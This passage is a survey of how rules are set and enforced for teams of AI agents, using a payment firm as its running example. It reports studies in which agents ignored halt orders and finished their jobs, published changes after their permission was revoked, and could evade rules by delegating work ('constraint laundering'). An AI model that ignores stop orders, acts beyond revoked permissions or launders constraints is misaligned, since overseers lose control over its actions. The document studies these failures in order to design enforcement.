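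With an honest host, the central system and the shared record both prevented all crime. With a dishonest host, the central system let through 71 crimes by the host's own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against those agents, and upheld all 55 of their false reports against innocent agents. When an organisation tried the same cheats against the shared record, there were no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

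The other agents didn't defend themselves against the dishonest host. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the simulation allowed it.

This system was only partly decentralised. The organisations applied and enforced the rule separately, but they all used the same rule, which the experimenters had written. The study shows that decentralised enforcement can protect the parties when they cannot trust whoever runs the central check. That protection matters less at the payment firm, where the treasury checks the firm's own agents. It would matter more if the firm's agents and a supplier's agents had to follow common rules.

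The zero-crime results also follow partly from the design, since the software was built to refuse those actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the agents had no means of attacking the protocol. They also designed the system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. The experiments had one model, one dominant offender and three to five runs of each kind, so the exact crime counts are weak evidence about other agents.

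### Changing a rule or order during a run

The enforced rules stayed the same throughout the market and town experiments. Other experiments, such as Zhang and colleagues' test of cached policies, changed what an agent was allowed to do while it was working.

The simplest policy change is an order to stop, which withdraws permission for all remaining actions. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt order after their first or second command. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, never stopped in 40 trials. When the order appeared in a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the job first.

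Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped partway through in 16 of 20 trials. When a notice told agents not to start, it had withdrawn in only 11 of 20 trials, the fewest of four leading models, while GPT-4o mini had withdrawn in all 20. A test of whether an agent obeys a ban before it starts may therefore not predict whether it will stop partway through.

Munirathinam then compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop, using a simulated task. Six models given a halt order stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120 trials. When the software running the agent checked for the order and ended the session itself, the agent stopped in all 120. That result follows from the design, but the software also never ended a session by mistake in 60 trials without an order. All the models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to a request.

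*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose permission to publish software was revoked while they were working. Without a permission check at the moment of publishing, all 12 changes whose permission had been revoked went through. Adding the check blocked every such change and still let all 12 permitted changes through. None of the agents running on GPT, Fable or Sonnet models checked whether its permission still held before first trying to publish.

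A separate test told models explicitly that the information behind an action was no longer valid, then had them proceed or abort. The Qwen model proceeded in 207 of 215 cases. The GPT model proceeded in only 4 of 215, but it also refused all 54 actions that were still valid, so a compliance rate means little without the share of permitted work that the agent completes. Fable had a better balance, proceeding with 8 of 128 invalid actions and 26 of 33 valid ones, though Fable's counts exclude the many cases that its provider refused to process.

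*Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) compared agents following an outdated policy with agents following its replacement. The updated policy reduced attempts at forbidden actions in 27 of 44 matched pairs of runs and increased them in 3. The monitor detected no forbidden attempts in 28 of the 44 runs with the updated policy, but only 10 of those 28 completed the task.

These experiments show that agents often fail to follow a change they have received, and that a check outside the agent can enforce a new restriction. None of them compares a centrally governed group with a self-governing one after the same rule change. Such a comparison could use a method from *AGIBenchmark* (2026). In some of its tasks, a fact such as an expense limit changes partway through, and a matched version of the task gives the final limit from the start. The difference in results between the two versions isolates the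 effect of the change.

*PAVE* (2026) simulates the withdrawal of enforcement and reports that the earlier studies it reviewed had not tested whether compliance recovers afterwards.

### What studies of teamwork can show about rules

Most experiments on central and decentralised agent teams concern who plans and assigns the work. The experimenters set the rules and score the teams on the tasks they finish, so the results can't show which arrangement makes agents obey a rule. They do give some idea of how much overhead there is when agents settle matters among themselves, and how well a central reviewer catches mistakes.

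#### Error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent, and its members can also talk to one another.

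The best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times.

| Team | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the work logs | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

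The revised paper explains that the figure of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, from the logs of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is not a ratio of failed tasks, since a single agent already fails 53.4% of them and even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as many. The paper separately puts the teams' rate of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The completion rates in the table imply lower ratios, from 0.98 for decentralised teams to 1.18 for independent ones.

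Centralised and decentralised teams completed almost the same share of tasks overall. Centralised teams did slightly better on financial analysis (63.1% against 60.9%), and decentralised teams did better on planning (33.2% against 28.2%). Both did much worse than a single agent on planning. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, which controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification didn't significantly predict performance.

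Central review caught somewhat more mistakes. Agents left out needed information in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams and 11.2% in decentralised ones, and contradicted themselves in 9.1% and 11.5% respectively. This weakly supports checking agents' work centrally. It supports central rules even less, because the reviewer was another language model judging the quality of an answer, whereas enforcing a payment limit only requires comparing two numbers, which software can do reliably anywhere that has the current limit.

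#### The cost of settling things together

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster teams of up to five agents finished 20-part programming projects than one agent did. The experimenters assigned the parts in advance in some teams, while the agents in other teams chose their own parts and coordinated by sending messages.

The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 with self-coordination, so a typical self-coordinating team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. The median number of failed software tests was 4 with assigned work and 19 with self-coordination. Self-coordinating agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work, and started parts that depended on unfinished ones. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing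 anything.

Self-coordination had one advantage. Other agents could take over a slow agent's unfinished work, so the typical wait for the slowest agent fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds per round.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the assigned teams "centralised", but no leader directed those teams while they worked. They had a fixed plan from people who already knew which parts depended on which. A central agent that had to work out these dependencies during the project might do less well.

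Agents that negotiated their own rules would probably need about as many messages and face similar delays each time, but they would negotiate less often than a team divides up work. A team has to divide up every new project, while an agreed rule can apply to thousands of actions. If the 100 payment agents stopped work for ten minutes to agree on a limit for an eight-hour day, they would postpone about 100 of the day's 4,800 payments, or about 2%. Negotiation would take up much more time if the limit changed every hour, or if each unusual invoice required a new agreement.

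The conflicts over files are more directly relevant to rules that depend on shared information. Two agents that both read the remaining budget and then spend it make the same kind of mistake as two agents that edit the same file. Assigning each agent its own part of the budget would prevent this, just as assigning files did, but agents that didn't need all of their part would hold unused money.

#### Between central and decentralised

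*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings ranging from fully central to fully decentralised coordination. In the fully central setting, a central planner handled the whole question. In the fully decentralised setting, agents decided among themselves whether to answer the question, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator split the question into parts and sent each part at random to either the central planner or the decentralised group. The settings differed in the size of the parts and the probability of sending each one to the group. Every agent ran on the same model.

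No level of centralisation was best on every test. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, a fully decentralised team answered 95.3% of questions correctly, compared with 21.7% for a fully centralised team. On another test, SMFR, the decentralised team scored only 4.2% and the centralised team 24.3%. An intermediate level of centralisation had the highest average in five of the six test conditions.

Peng and colleagues warn that their results don't show that mixing central and decentralised control caused the gains. The fully central and fully decentralised teams worked on undivided questions, while every intermediate team had a coordinator to split them. On BBH, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 75.0% between the fully central setting and the next one, which still sent 99.98% of the parts to the central planner. Since so little work had moved to the decentralised group, the improvement must have come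 mainly from splitting the question and combining the answers.

The best intermediate settings were mostly at or near one extreme. In one condition, the best setting sent every part to the decentralised group, and in two others it sent almost every part to the central planner. The best setting clearly mixed the two only on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a fifth of the parts went to the group. It scored 66.7%, barely above the 65.9% of an almost entirely central setting.

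The same rules bound the agents in all 15 settings. The results can help a designer decide how to divide up a mathematics problem, but they are not evidence that a payment limit works better when the treasury and the agents share control of it.

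## Deciding which rules to set centrally

The experiments so far don't show whether agents follow a rule better when a central authority makes it or when they make it themselves. A designer therefore has to weigh the arguments, most of which apply only to some rules. The payment firm could set its limit centrally and still let the agents choose how to word a payment reference.

### The case for central control

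A central authority can change the rule for every agent at once. With one edit, the treasury can change the limit for all 100 agents and any that the firm starts later. This works only if every machine receives the change and every payment passes through the treasury's check.

Central control also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions and for the guardrails around it, because the threat of dismissal or liability doesn't deter an agent. But central departments don't guarantee accountability. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms in which separate teams own the model, the infrastructure and the policy, so nobody can reconstruct who authorised a disputed action. Accountability comes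 from a named owner for each rule and a record of each change. A firm could require both even for rules that agents vote on, with the person who gave them the vote as the named owner.

Agents can also jointly cause harm that none of them causes alone, and an authority that can see all of them is better placed to notice it. Goujon gives an example from computer operations. One agent mistakes a burst of legitimate traffic for an attack and holds it back. A second agent sees traffic fall and shuts down some servers. The first agent then releases the traffic onto the servers that remain.

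A central decision point that judged these actions one at a time might approve them all. To catch the problem, it would need a shared record and a rule about the combined effect. Goujon's remedy for this example is a rule that each agent can follow separately. An agent may reverse its last decision only if the reversal brings at least a set improvement.

### The case against central control

The centre can become a bottleneck if it has too little computing power or too few staff. The payment firm has enough computing power, since the prototype of Joshi and colleagues would process an hour's 600 decisions in less than six seconds. Goujon considers a system with 100,000 actions a second and doesn't claim that the design would cope, but suggests dividing the work by domain and authorising some classes of action in advance. Goujon rules out reusing stored verdicts, because that would delay the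 effect of a revocation.

Staff are a tighter constraint. If a treasury officer spent three minutes on an exception for each of the 60 payments an hour above $2,000, the firm would need three officers doing nothing else. In Goujon's illustrative budget for a system of 500 components, the people who write, audit and maintain the rules account for 60% of the annual running cost. These staffing demands are a reason to delegate some rule-making, or to write rules that need fewer exceptions.

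The centre is also a single point of failure if it evaluates every action, but not if each machine can apply its own copy of the rules. As a compromise, Goujon has the centre issue a "capability envelope" in advance, which permits certain actions on certain resources, up to a quota and for a short time. A local check verifies the envelope without contacting the centre. Agents cannot create or extend envelopes.

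Envelopes cover only reversible actions of low or moderate importance. Goujon excludes actions with a financial effect, so during an outage the payment agents could read invoices and prepare payments but not send money. The list of cancelled envelopes also has to be more reliable than the central policy engine, or the list becomes the new single point of failure.

A further objection is that the centre doesn't know enough about local circumstances. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. It found 1,127 rules that software could check by observing the agent's actions and files. Only 26.4% of these rules contained all the information needed to enforce them. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9.4% on facts about the current task, such as whether the user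 had given approval.

A central authority could not have written most of these rules in enforceable form because it lacked the local details. It could still have required agents to run tests before committing code, and left each agent to supply the command. Coding rules may also depend more on context than other rules do. For example, "No payment above $2,000" can be written without any local facts.

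#### One mistake everywhere

Central changes spread quickly, which is dangerous when they are wrong. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its cloud outage that year. On 29 May, Google added code for checking quota policies and released it region by region. The faulty part never ran during that release, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, someone made such a change and left some fields blank by mistake. Google did not stage the policy change as it had the code, so its database copied the change around the world within seconds, and the code could not handle the error properly. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) gives the same sequence.

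The treasury could make a similar mistake by saving a blank limit, which the software might treat as zero or as no limit. Running the previous day's 4,800 payments through the new rule would reveal the mistake. At 10 milliseconds each, this would take 48 seconds, which is short enough even for an urgent change.

A deliberate attack is harder to catch, because someone who holds the treasury's signing key can publish a harmful rule that looks genuine. Goujon finds no strong technical defence against such an insider and relies on requiring two people to approve a policy. Local rule-making would limit the damage to one office's agents, but only if the offices are independent. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification appears in every agent created from it. The model is therefore also a single point of failure for a hundred self-governing copies of it.

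### Agents that create other agents

In *Governing AI that actually listens*, a 2026 opinion piece published by the privacy association IAPP, Mavračić argues that central oversight collapses when one agent creates ten more, or when 10,000 agents work across many networks and countries. Conditions change before a reviewer can finish a checklist, and a central dashboard may show that all is well when it isn't. Mavračić proposes that each agent carry its own executable rules and apply them when it makes a decision.

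This is a good argument against relying on periodic reviews and dashboards, which can't stop an action, but a weaker one against making rules centrally. Someone still has to write the rules that travel with an agent, and the agent's copy can become outdated. If the agent applies the rules itself, it can choose not to follow them, so the copy should be kept in a separate check that the agent can't alter.

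A large number of agents is not a problem in itself either. If every payment agent created ten others that worked at the same pace, the firm would have 1,100 agents making 6,600 payments an hour. One decision point would be busy for about 66 seconds of each hour. A rule written for the group "payment agents" would cover the new agents as soon as they joined the group. Mavračić gives no measurements to the contrary.

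A spending limit for each agent fails when agents can create other agents. If each may spend $5,000 an hour, an agent that creates ten others controls $55,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, prevents this by taking each new agent's budget out of the budget of the agent that created it. An agent with $5,000 that gives $1,500 to each of two sub-agents keeps $2,000, and the three together cannot spend more than $5,000.

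However, AESP also requires a person to sign the certificate and policy of every sub-agent. If agents created sub-agents every few minutes, this would bring back the bottleneck that worries Mavračić. Approving a standard type of sub-agent in advance would avoid most of it.

Responsibility for rule violations is harder to divide among agents than money. Kaptein and colleagues give an organisation a budget for the expected number of violations by all its agents. They leave open how a sub-agent's violations should count towards that budget, and whether those violations should also count against the agent that delegated the work.

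### When agents agree but a separate authority decides

In Goujon's AAM/5C model, agents can reach agreements among themselves, but these are only proposals. In the horizontal control loop, an agent negotiates with the agents it directly depends on. In the vertical loop, a separate authority checks the agreement against signed policies before any action is taken.

Goujon gives a reason for each loop. Agents have to coordinate because actions that are acceptable separately can conflict. They also need a separate authority because they might agree on something forbidden, or an attacker might control one of them.

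Suppose two payment agents share an account that contains $3,000. One wants to pay $2,000 and the other $1,800. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The agents compare due dates and agree that the $2,000 payment should go first.
2. The first agent submits the payment to a component called the governor, which applies the signed policies mechanically.
3. If the governor approves, another component issues a single-use token for that payment, valid for less than a second.
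4. The bank gateway checks that the token matches the payment, logs it and sends the money.

If the agents had agreed to send $5,000, the governor would have refused, however many of them supported it. The governor may use an agent's own claims only to make a verdict stricter. If an agent reports low confidence, the governor can lower its limit, but high confidence never raises it.

The separate authority also reduces the damage from compromised agents. Suppose five agents decide by simple majority. Two different majorities of three may have only one member in common, and if an attacker controls that member, it can support two incompatible decisions. To tolerate *f* compromised agents out of *n*, any two deciding groups of size *q* must share more than *f* members, and the honest agents must be able to form a group without the others:

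2q − n > f and q ≤ n − f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

With five agents, a decision therefore needs four votes and can withstand one compromised agent. Two compromised agents could block every decision by withholding their votes. Three could produce contradictory agreements, but neither agreement would take effect without the governor's approval.

The governor is the weak point because, as Goujon acknowledges, an attacker who took it over could expand what agents are allowed to do without having to compromise anything else. Goujon also reports no measurements, so the design's speed and reliability are still unknown.

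### Local rules that can only tighten central ones

A regional office might want a $1,500 limit because its genuine invoices are rarely larger. Joshi and colleagues leave open the problem of how to let the office add such a rule without also letting it override the treasury's.

A new prohibition narrows what agents may do, but a new permission widens it, and a dispensation cancels a duty. A system therefore can't protect the central rules just by accepting additions and rejecting deletions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) states the needed property, that adding rules or context should never widen what an agent may do. In its algebra, an action goes ahead only if every independent set of policies allows it, and later delegation can't remove a duty to get approval or keep evidence.

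For a numerical limit, this is simple:

effective limit = min(treasury's limit, region's limit)

If the region chooses $1,500, its agents stop at $1,500. If it chooses $3,000, they still stop at the treasury's limit of $2,000. If the treasury later cuts its limit to $1,000, the region's agents stop at $1,000 without anyone editing the regional rule. In a system where the regional rule replaced the central one, agents with a regional limit of $1,500 would still stop at $1,500.

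ActPlane solves part of the more general problem by enforcing rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Rules loaded before the agent starts count as coming from a higher authority, and the agent can't change them. The agent can then add rules for itself, using what it knows about the project. An attacker who controls the agent can weaken the rules it wrote, but not those loaded before it started. The kernel can detect commands, file access and network connections, but ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, so it would be poorly suited to enforcing a limit on payment amounts.

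Allowing regions only to tighten the rules protects the firm from paying too much, but not from paying too little. A regional office could set its limit to zero and stop payments that the firm owes, so the treasury would also have to set a minimum for regional limits. An office with a good reason to pay $3,000 would still have to ask the treasury.

### Limits that follow delegated work

An agent can get round a rule by giving the work to another agent that the rule doesn't bind. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, calls this "constraint laundering". SARC is a design for governing agents at runtime, and in it an agent that takes on delegated work inherits the constraints of the agent that delegated it. Its authority for that work is whatever all the agents in the chain have in common:

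authority after k handovers = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Each handover can narrow this authority or leave it unchanged, but never widen it. Suppose a payment agent may pay approved suppliers up to $2,000, and it passes an invoice to a repairs agent that may pay anyone up to $50,000. For that invoice, the repairs agent may pay only an approved supplier, up to $2,000. The bank gateway has to apply this combined authority, because if it checks only the repairs agent's login, it will allow a payment of up to $50,000 to anyone.

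Tallam points out that existing policy engines state permissions in absolute terms and have no built-in way to limit delegated authority to a part of the delegator's own. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes two further restrictions. A delegator could make the authority valid only under certain conditions, such as within one region, or limit how many times agents can pass it on.

Sometimes the agent at the end of the chain lacks the information to apply a rule it has inherited. Suppose the firm forbids payments to suppliers it is in dispute with, and only the dispatcher has the list of disputes. Besanson proposes applying the rule at the last point in the chain where the necessary information is available. Here the dispatcher would check the supplier before handing over the invoice, but this check would miss a dispute that began after the handover.

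Inheritance can also block useful work by specialists. Suppose payment agents aren't allowed to trade currencies, and one asks a currency agent to buy euros. The two agents share no authority for that trade, so SARC stops it. The firm would have to authorise payment agents to make such trades through the currency agent. Besanson's simulation covers purchases by a single agent, so it doesn't test how well inheritance works between agents.

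### Agents with different owners

All these designs depend on someone having authority over every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, or the agents have no common authority. A firm can leave the first situation without noticing. For example, if a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails from the payment agents, the treasury governs only its own side of the conversation.

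*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes how two organisations can cooperate while sharing little more than the public keys they need to verify each other's certificates. Each keeps its own rules, log and list of approved software. When an agent from the first organisation requests data, it signs the request and attaches its certificate. The second organisation checks both, confirms that it hasn't revoked its trust in the first, and applies its own policy. In the paper's example, outside agents may read records but never change them. Neither organisation has to trust the other's model, because the owner of the data decides whether to allow each request.

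The treasury can use the same principle. It can't forbid a supplier's agent to ask for a change of bank details, but it can make its own system refuse the change until a staff member has phoned the supplier.

This gives each owner control over its own systems, but it doesn't create common rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists four problems that remain:

- whether to believe an unfamiliar organisation's statement about what its agent may do
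- what a task described in ordinary language permits in another organisation's systems
- whose records count when a chain of actions across several organisations causes harm
- how much of that chain each organisation has to reveal

Older systems for sharing logins between organisations were designed for people who sign in under an arrangement made in advance. But agents create sub-agents on demand, and the chain of agents behind one action can cross four or five organisational boundaries. Until a standard covers such chains, owners who want a common rule have to negotiate it.

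### A procedure for sorting rules

A designer can sort the rules one at a time instead of choosing a single arrangement for the whole system.

1. Identify who owns the agents. An owner can make rules for its own agents and systems, but a rule that binds anyone else's agents needs their agreement.
2. Estimate the harm from one breach, and from every agent making the same breach until someone notices. If the harm is serious or hard to undo, a named authority should make the rule and a check outside the agents should enforce it. If the harm is small and easy to correct, the agents can settle the matter themselves.
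3. Find out who has the facts. If they are local, the centre can set outer limits and leave the rest to a local office or the agent. If the rule depends on what all the agents are doing, the decision needs shared information.
4. Compare the time available for each decision with the time the centre needs. If the centre is too slow, a local component should apply a copy of the rule.
5. Consider how often the link to the centre fails. If it fails often, the centre can issue permissions in advance, with a quota and an expiry time that keep the possible harm acceptable.

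The need for speed affects where software applies a rule more than who should set it. One of Mavračić's examples is a medical device that decides at 2 a.m. whether to give insulin. Waiting for a central decision could harm the patient, but so could letting the device choose its own maximum dose. The device should therefore apply limits that its clinicians have set.

Applied to four of the payment firm's rules, the procedure gives these results:

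| Rule | Who makes it | Where software applies it |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $2,000 | The treasury; regions may set a lower limit | At the gateway, or in a check on each machine |
| No more than $500,000 an hour in total | The treasury | On each machine, which has its own share of the total |
| Query unusual invoices | The treasury lists the clearest signs; agents judge the rest | In the agent, with an external check for the listed signs |
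| Use a payment reference that the supplier's system can match | The firm's agents and each supplier's | In the agents |

The payment limit is the clearest case for central control because the firm owns all the agents, money is hard to recover, and the rule can be applied without local facts. Each agent makes a payment only every ten minutes, so it has plenty of time to check with the centre. If the link is unreliable, the machines can apply copies of the limit, with permissions that expire.

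The limit on the hourly total is just as important, but no machine has a record of what the others have spent. The treasury can reserve $5,000 an hour for each of the 100 machines, which keeps the total within $500,000 even if every link fails. An agent with three $2,000 invoices could then pay only two of them in that hour. While the link works, the centre can transfer unused money from another machine to cover the third.

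Recognising an unusual invoice takes judgement and knowledge of the supplier, which the agent is more likely to have. An unnecessary query only delays a payment, and the central limit caps the loss from a missed invoice at $2,000 per payment. Some signs, such as new bank details on an invoice, are too serious to leave to the agent, so an external check should hold those payments.

The firm can't impose a reference format on its suppliers, and only the supplier knows what its system can match. A mistake in the format is easy to correct, so the agents on both sides can agree on it. Their agreement must not extend to anything else. If a supplier's agent proposes a new bank account in the same message, the payment agent can accept the format, but the new account still has to go through the firm's own check.

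## Resolving rules that conflict

When several offices can write rules for the same agents, some of those rules will conflict. Baracaldo (2026) points out in *From Alignment to Access Control* that firms' AI systems must comply with many overlapping policies at once, while enforcement tools tend to handle one at a time.

Suppose a contract requires a payment agent to pay a supplier's $6,000 invoice by 17:00, but at noon the treasury cuts the agent's payment limit to $2,000. The agent now has a duty to make a payment that the limit forbids. The system needs a way to decide which rule prevails, and the firm needs to know what happens to the duty if the limit prevails.

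### Kinds of conflict

Two rules can conflict only if they overlap, meaning that some agent or target appears in both. *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1994) distinguishes between conflicts that software can recognise from the form of the rules and conflicts that depend on what the actions mean.

A permission can contradict a prohibition. Moffett and Sloman give the example of one rule that permits the accounts supervisor to sign payment cheques and another that forbids it. They regard this kind of conflict as very serious, because an automated system has no basis for choosing between the rules and may come to a standstill.

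An obligation can also contradict a prohibition, as when the supervisor must sign every approved cheque but may not sign cheques. They consider this less serious because the outcome is clear: the supervisor starts the action and the enforcement point blocks it. That is true for the control system, but the organisation still has an unpaid bill. They add that the conflict may only reflect a half-finished reorganisation, or it may halt the organisation's work. The $6,000 invoice is a conflict of this kind.

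In other cases the rules look compatible, and only someone who knows the business can see the problem.

| Conflict | Example from Moffett and Sloman | Example at the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One person may both enter a payment and sign the cheque | One agent may both add a supplier and pay it |
| Conflict of interests | A bank advises one client on a takeover and other clients on investments that the takeover would affect | One agent handles a disputed invoice for both the firm and the supplier |
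| Several managers | One manager takes a computer out of service while another schedules work on it | One agent puts an invoice on hold while another pays it |
| Shared resources | Two duties together need more money than there is | Two $2,000 invoices fall due on an account that holds $3,000 |
| Self-management | A manager approves their own expenses | An agent approves its own exception to the limit |

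Overlap can be useful. Two security administrators often have the same powers so that one can cover for the other. Moffett and Sloman suggest giving only one of them the duty to act at a time, and passing it to the backup when the first is unavailable. The payment firm could do the same with two agents that are both permitted to pay the same invoice, so that the supplier isn't paid twice. If the firm can't rely on the agent without the duty not to pay, it also has to remove that agent's permission.

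Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, conclude that it is neither possible nor desirable to prevent all overlaps.

### Which conflicts can be found in advance

Before rules take effect, software such as KAoS can find a prohibition that conflicts with a permission or an obligation. It only has to check whether both rules cover the same agents, action and targets, without interpreting what "sign" or "pay" means.

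A check like this finds possible conflicts. The contract and the limit clash only when the supplier sends an invoice for more than $2,000, which may never happen. The check can also miss conflicts that arise later. If an agent joins a second group after the check, it may come under two sets of rules that nobody has compared.

To check separation of duties, the software needs someone to supply a table of pairs of actions that no agent may combine. It can then look for any agent with permission for both actions in a pair. This check is stricter than necessary, because an agent that may enter and approve payments does no harm if it never approves a payment it entered. Under a more flexible rule, the system records which agent entered each payment and refuses approval from that agent, but it can apply this rule only at runtime.

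Conflicts over shared money also appear only at runtime, because they depend on the balance. The system never detects some conflicts. Moffett and Sloman describe a computer that two applications represent as separate objects, so that neither can detect the other's interference. The payment firm would have this problem if it had entered the same supplier twice under different names. A ban on paying the supplier under one name wouldn't stop payments under the other, and the firm would have to prevent the duplication when it designed its records.

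A checker can produce more warnings than anyone has time to read. Lupu and Sloman describe a tool for analysing conflicts, and propose ignoring conflicts that a precedence rule already settles. This saves work, but if prohibitions always prevail, the clash between the contract and the limit counts as settled, and nobody learns that the firm is about to break the contract. A checker should therefore still report every overridden obligation.

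### Five ways to decide which rule prevails

#### The prohibition prevails

If prohibitions always override permissions, one prohibition is enough to block an action, however many rules permit it. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the rules or in what order, and a mistaken permission can't allow something that another rule prohibits.

The drawback is that nobody can make an exception by adding a permission. To exempt one supplier, the treasury would have to rewrite the limit, much as KAoS split Arabello's ban on outside messages. Anyone who can write a prohibition can also stop payments. *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2008) suggests that prohibitions may need to prevail in military systems, that letting permissions prevail may suit open systems better, and that administrators should choose the method for each system.

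#### The more specific rule prevails

This method makes exceptions easy. If students may not use colour printers but doctoral students may, the narrower rule applies to a doctoral student.

It is often unclear which rule is narrower. One rule might cover all payment agents and a single supplier, while another covers the Leeds office's agents and all suppliers. Dong and colleagues explain how Ponder2, a policy system that arranges agents and targets in a tree of groups, settles this:

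1. It counts the steps up the tree from the agent to the group that the rule names, and adds the steps from the target to its group. The rule with the lower total prevails.
2. If the totals are equal, the rule whose group is closer to the agent prevails.
3. If the rules are still tied, the prohibition prevails.

This always produces an answer, but the answer depends on the shape of the tree. If the firm adds a layer of regional groups, one rule's total may rise and the other rule may start to win, although nobody has changed either rule.

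An agent that belongs to several groups can reach the same target by several paths. Ponder2 evaluates each path and blocks the action if any of them ends in refusal. In Dong and colleagues' example, a doctoral student who also belongs to a research group sends a job to a colour printer. Six rules apply along four paths, and the job can go ahead because all four paths end in permission.

When narrower rules take precedence, anyone who can write them can get around broader ones. A regional office could avoid the treasury's limit by writing a separate permission for each supplier. Ponder2 therefore lets an administrator label a rule "final". A final rule overrides any ordinary rule, and if two final rules conflict, the more general one applies.

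#### The higher number prevails

Numbered priorities are easy to write and resolve any conflict between rules whose numbers differ. But each number ranks a rule against all the others, including those its author wasn't thinking about. Suppose the permission to pay the contract supplier has priority 50, the treasury's limit has 100, and a ban on payments to sanctioned countries has 120. If the legal department raises the permission to 150 so that it overrides the limit, the permission also overrides the sanctions ban.

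Two conflicting rules can also have the same priority number, and in systems that only label rules strong or weak, two strong rules can conflict. Moffett and Sloman describe a scheme from American military security that avoids these ties by reserving each level for one kind of rule. Refusal by default is at the bottom, permissions that individuals grant are in the middle, and mandatory prohibitions are at the top. Rules at the same level all have the same effect, so they can't contradict each other.

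#### The newer rule prevails

Giving priority to the newer rule works for corrections, since the treasury presumably meant its noon limit to replace the morning's. But when rules cover different subjects, the date is a poor guide to importance. A minor update to an office's rules could override a long-standing ban on paying sanctioned countries.

A rule's date can also change when its content doesn't. If the treasury withdraws a faulty limit by republishing version 41 as version 43, the old limit becomes the newest rule and overrides any exception written between the two. Machines also have to compare publication times, because they may receive the same two rules in different orders.

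#### The higher authority prevails

When two rules conflict, a system can follow the one set by the higher authority, as organisations often do when settling disputes between people. The system needs a ranking of authorities and a reliable record of who wrote each rule. This method cannot resolve a conflict when neither authority outranks the other, as with two separate companies, or with a treasury and a regional office that report to different directors. It can also let a director's general instruction override a carefully considered local exception.

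A system can rank the sources of rules instead of the people who write them. In SARC, Besanson ranks regulation above contracts and contracts above a firm's own operating rules, but uses this ranking only to decide which escalation takes precedence. If a firm applied it to every conflict, the supplier's contract would override the treasury's limit.

### What policy languages do

XACML, a widely used standard for access rules, lets policy writers choose a method, called a combining algorithm, for combining the rules in each policy. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that adapts XACML's model to other data formats, describes the main algorithms.

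| Algorithm | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One refusal outweighs any number of permissions |
| Permit-overrides | One permission outweighs any number of refusals |
| First-applicable | The first rule in the list that applies decides |
| Deny-unless-permit | It permits if any rule permits, and otherwise refuses |
| Permit-unless-deny | It refuses if any rule refuses, and otherwise permits |

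The last two always return a permission or a refusal, as Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* explains, whereas the others can also return "not applicable" or "indeterminate". OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) also includes only-one-applicable, which gives an error if more than one policy applies. OASIS removed that algorithm in its draft of version 4.0.

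A policy can contain other policies, each with its own algorithm. The treasury could put a region's rules in a policy that uses permit-overrides, then put that policy and the treasury's own limit in a larger policy that uses deny-overrides. The region could then make exceptions to its own rules but not to the treasury's limit. This protects the limit only if the region can't edit the larger policy.

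Cedar uses one fixed method to resolve conflicts between rules. It refuses any action that no rule permits, and a single matching prohibition overrides every permission. The order of the rules makes no difference, so an administrator can add a prohibition without checking its position.

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, combine several methods in a fixed order. UPA is a design from the company SuperAgentX AI for governing a firm's agents. When several rules match an action, it compares them by:

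1. priority, with the higher number winning
2. effect, with "deny" ahead of "approve" and "approve" ahead of "allow"
3. specificity, with the narrower rule winning
4. version, if the rules are still tied

"Approve" means that the action waits for a person's approval. All the rules left after the second step have the same effect, so the last two steps can't change whether the action goes ahead, though they might determine who has to approve it. A narrow permission overrides a broad prohibition only if it has a higher number.

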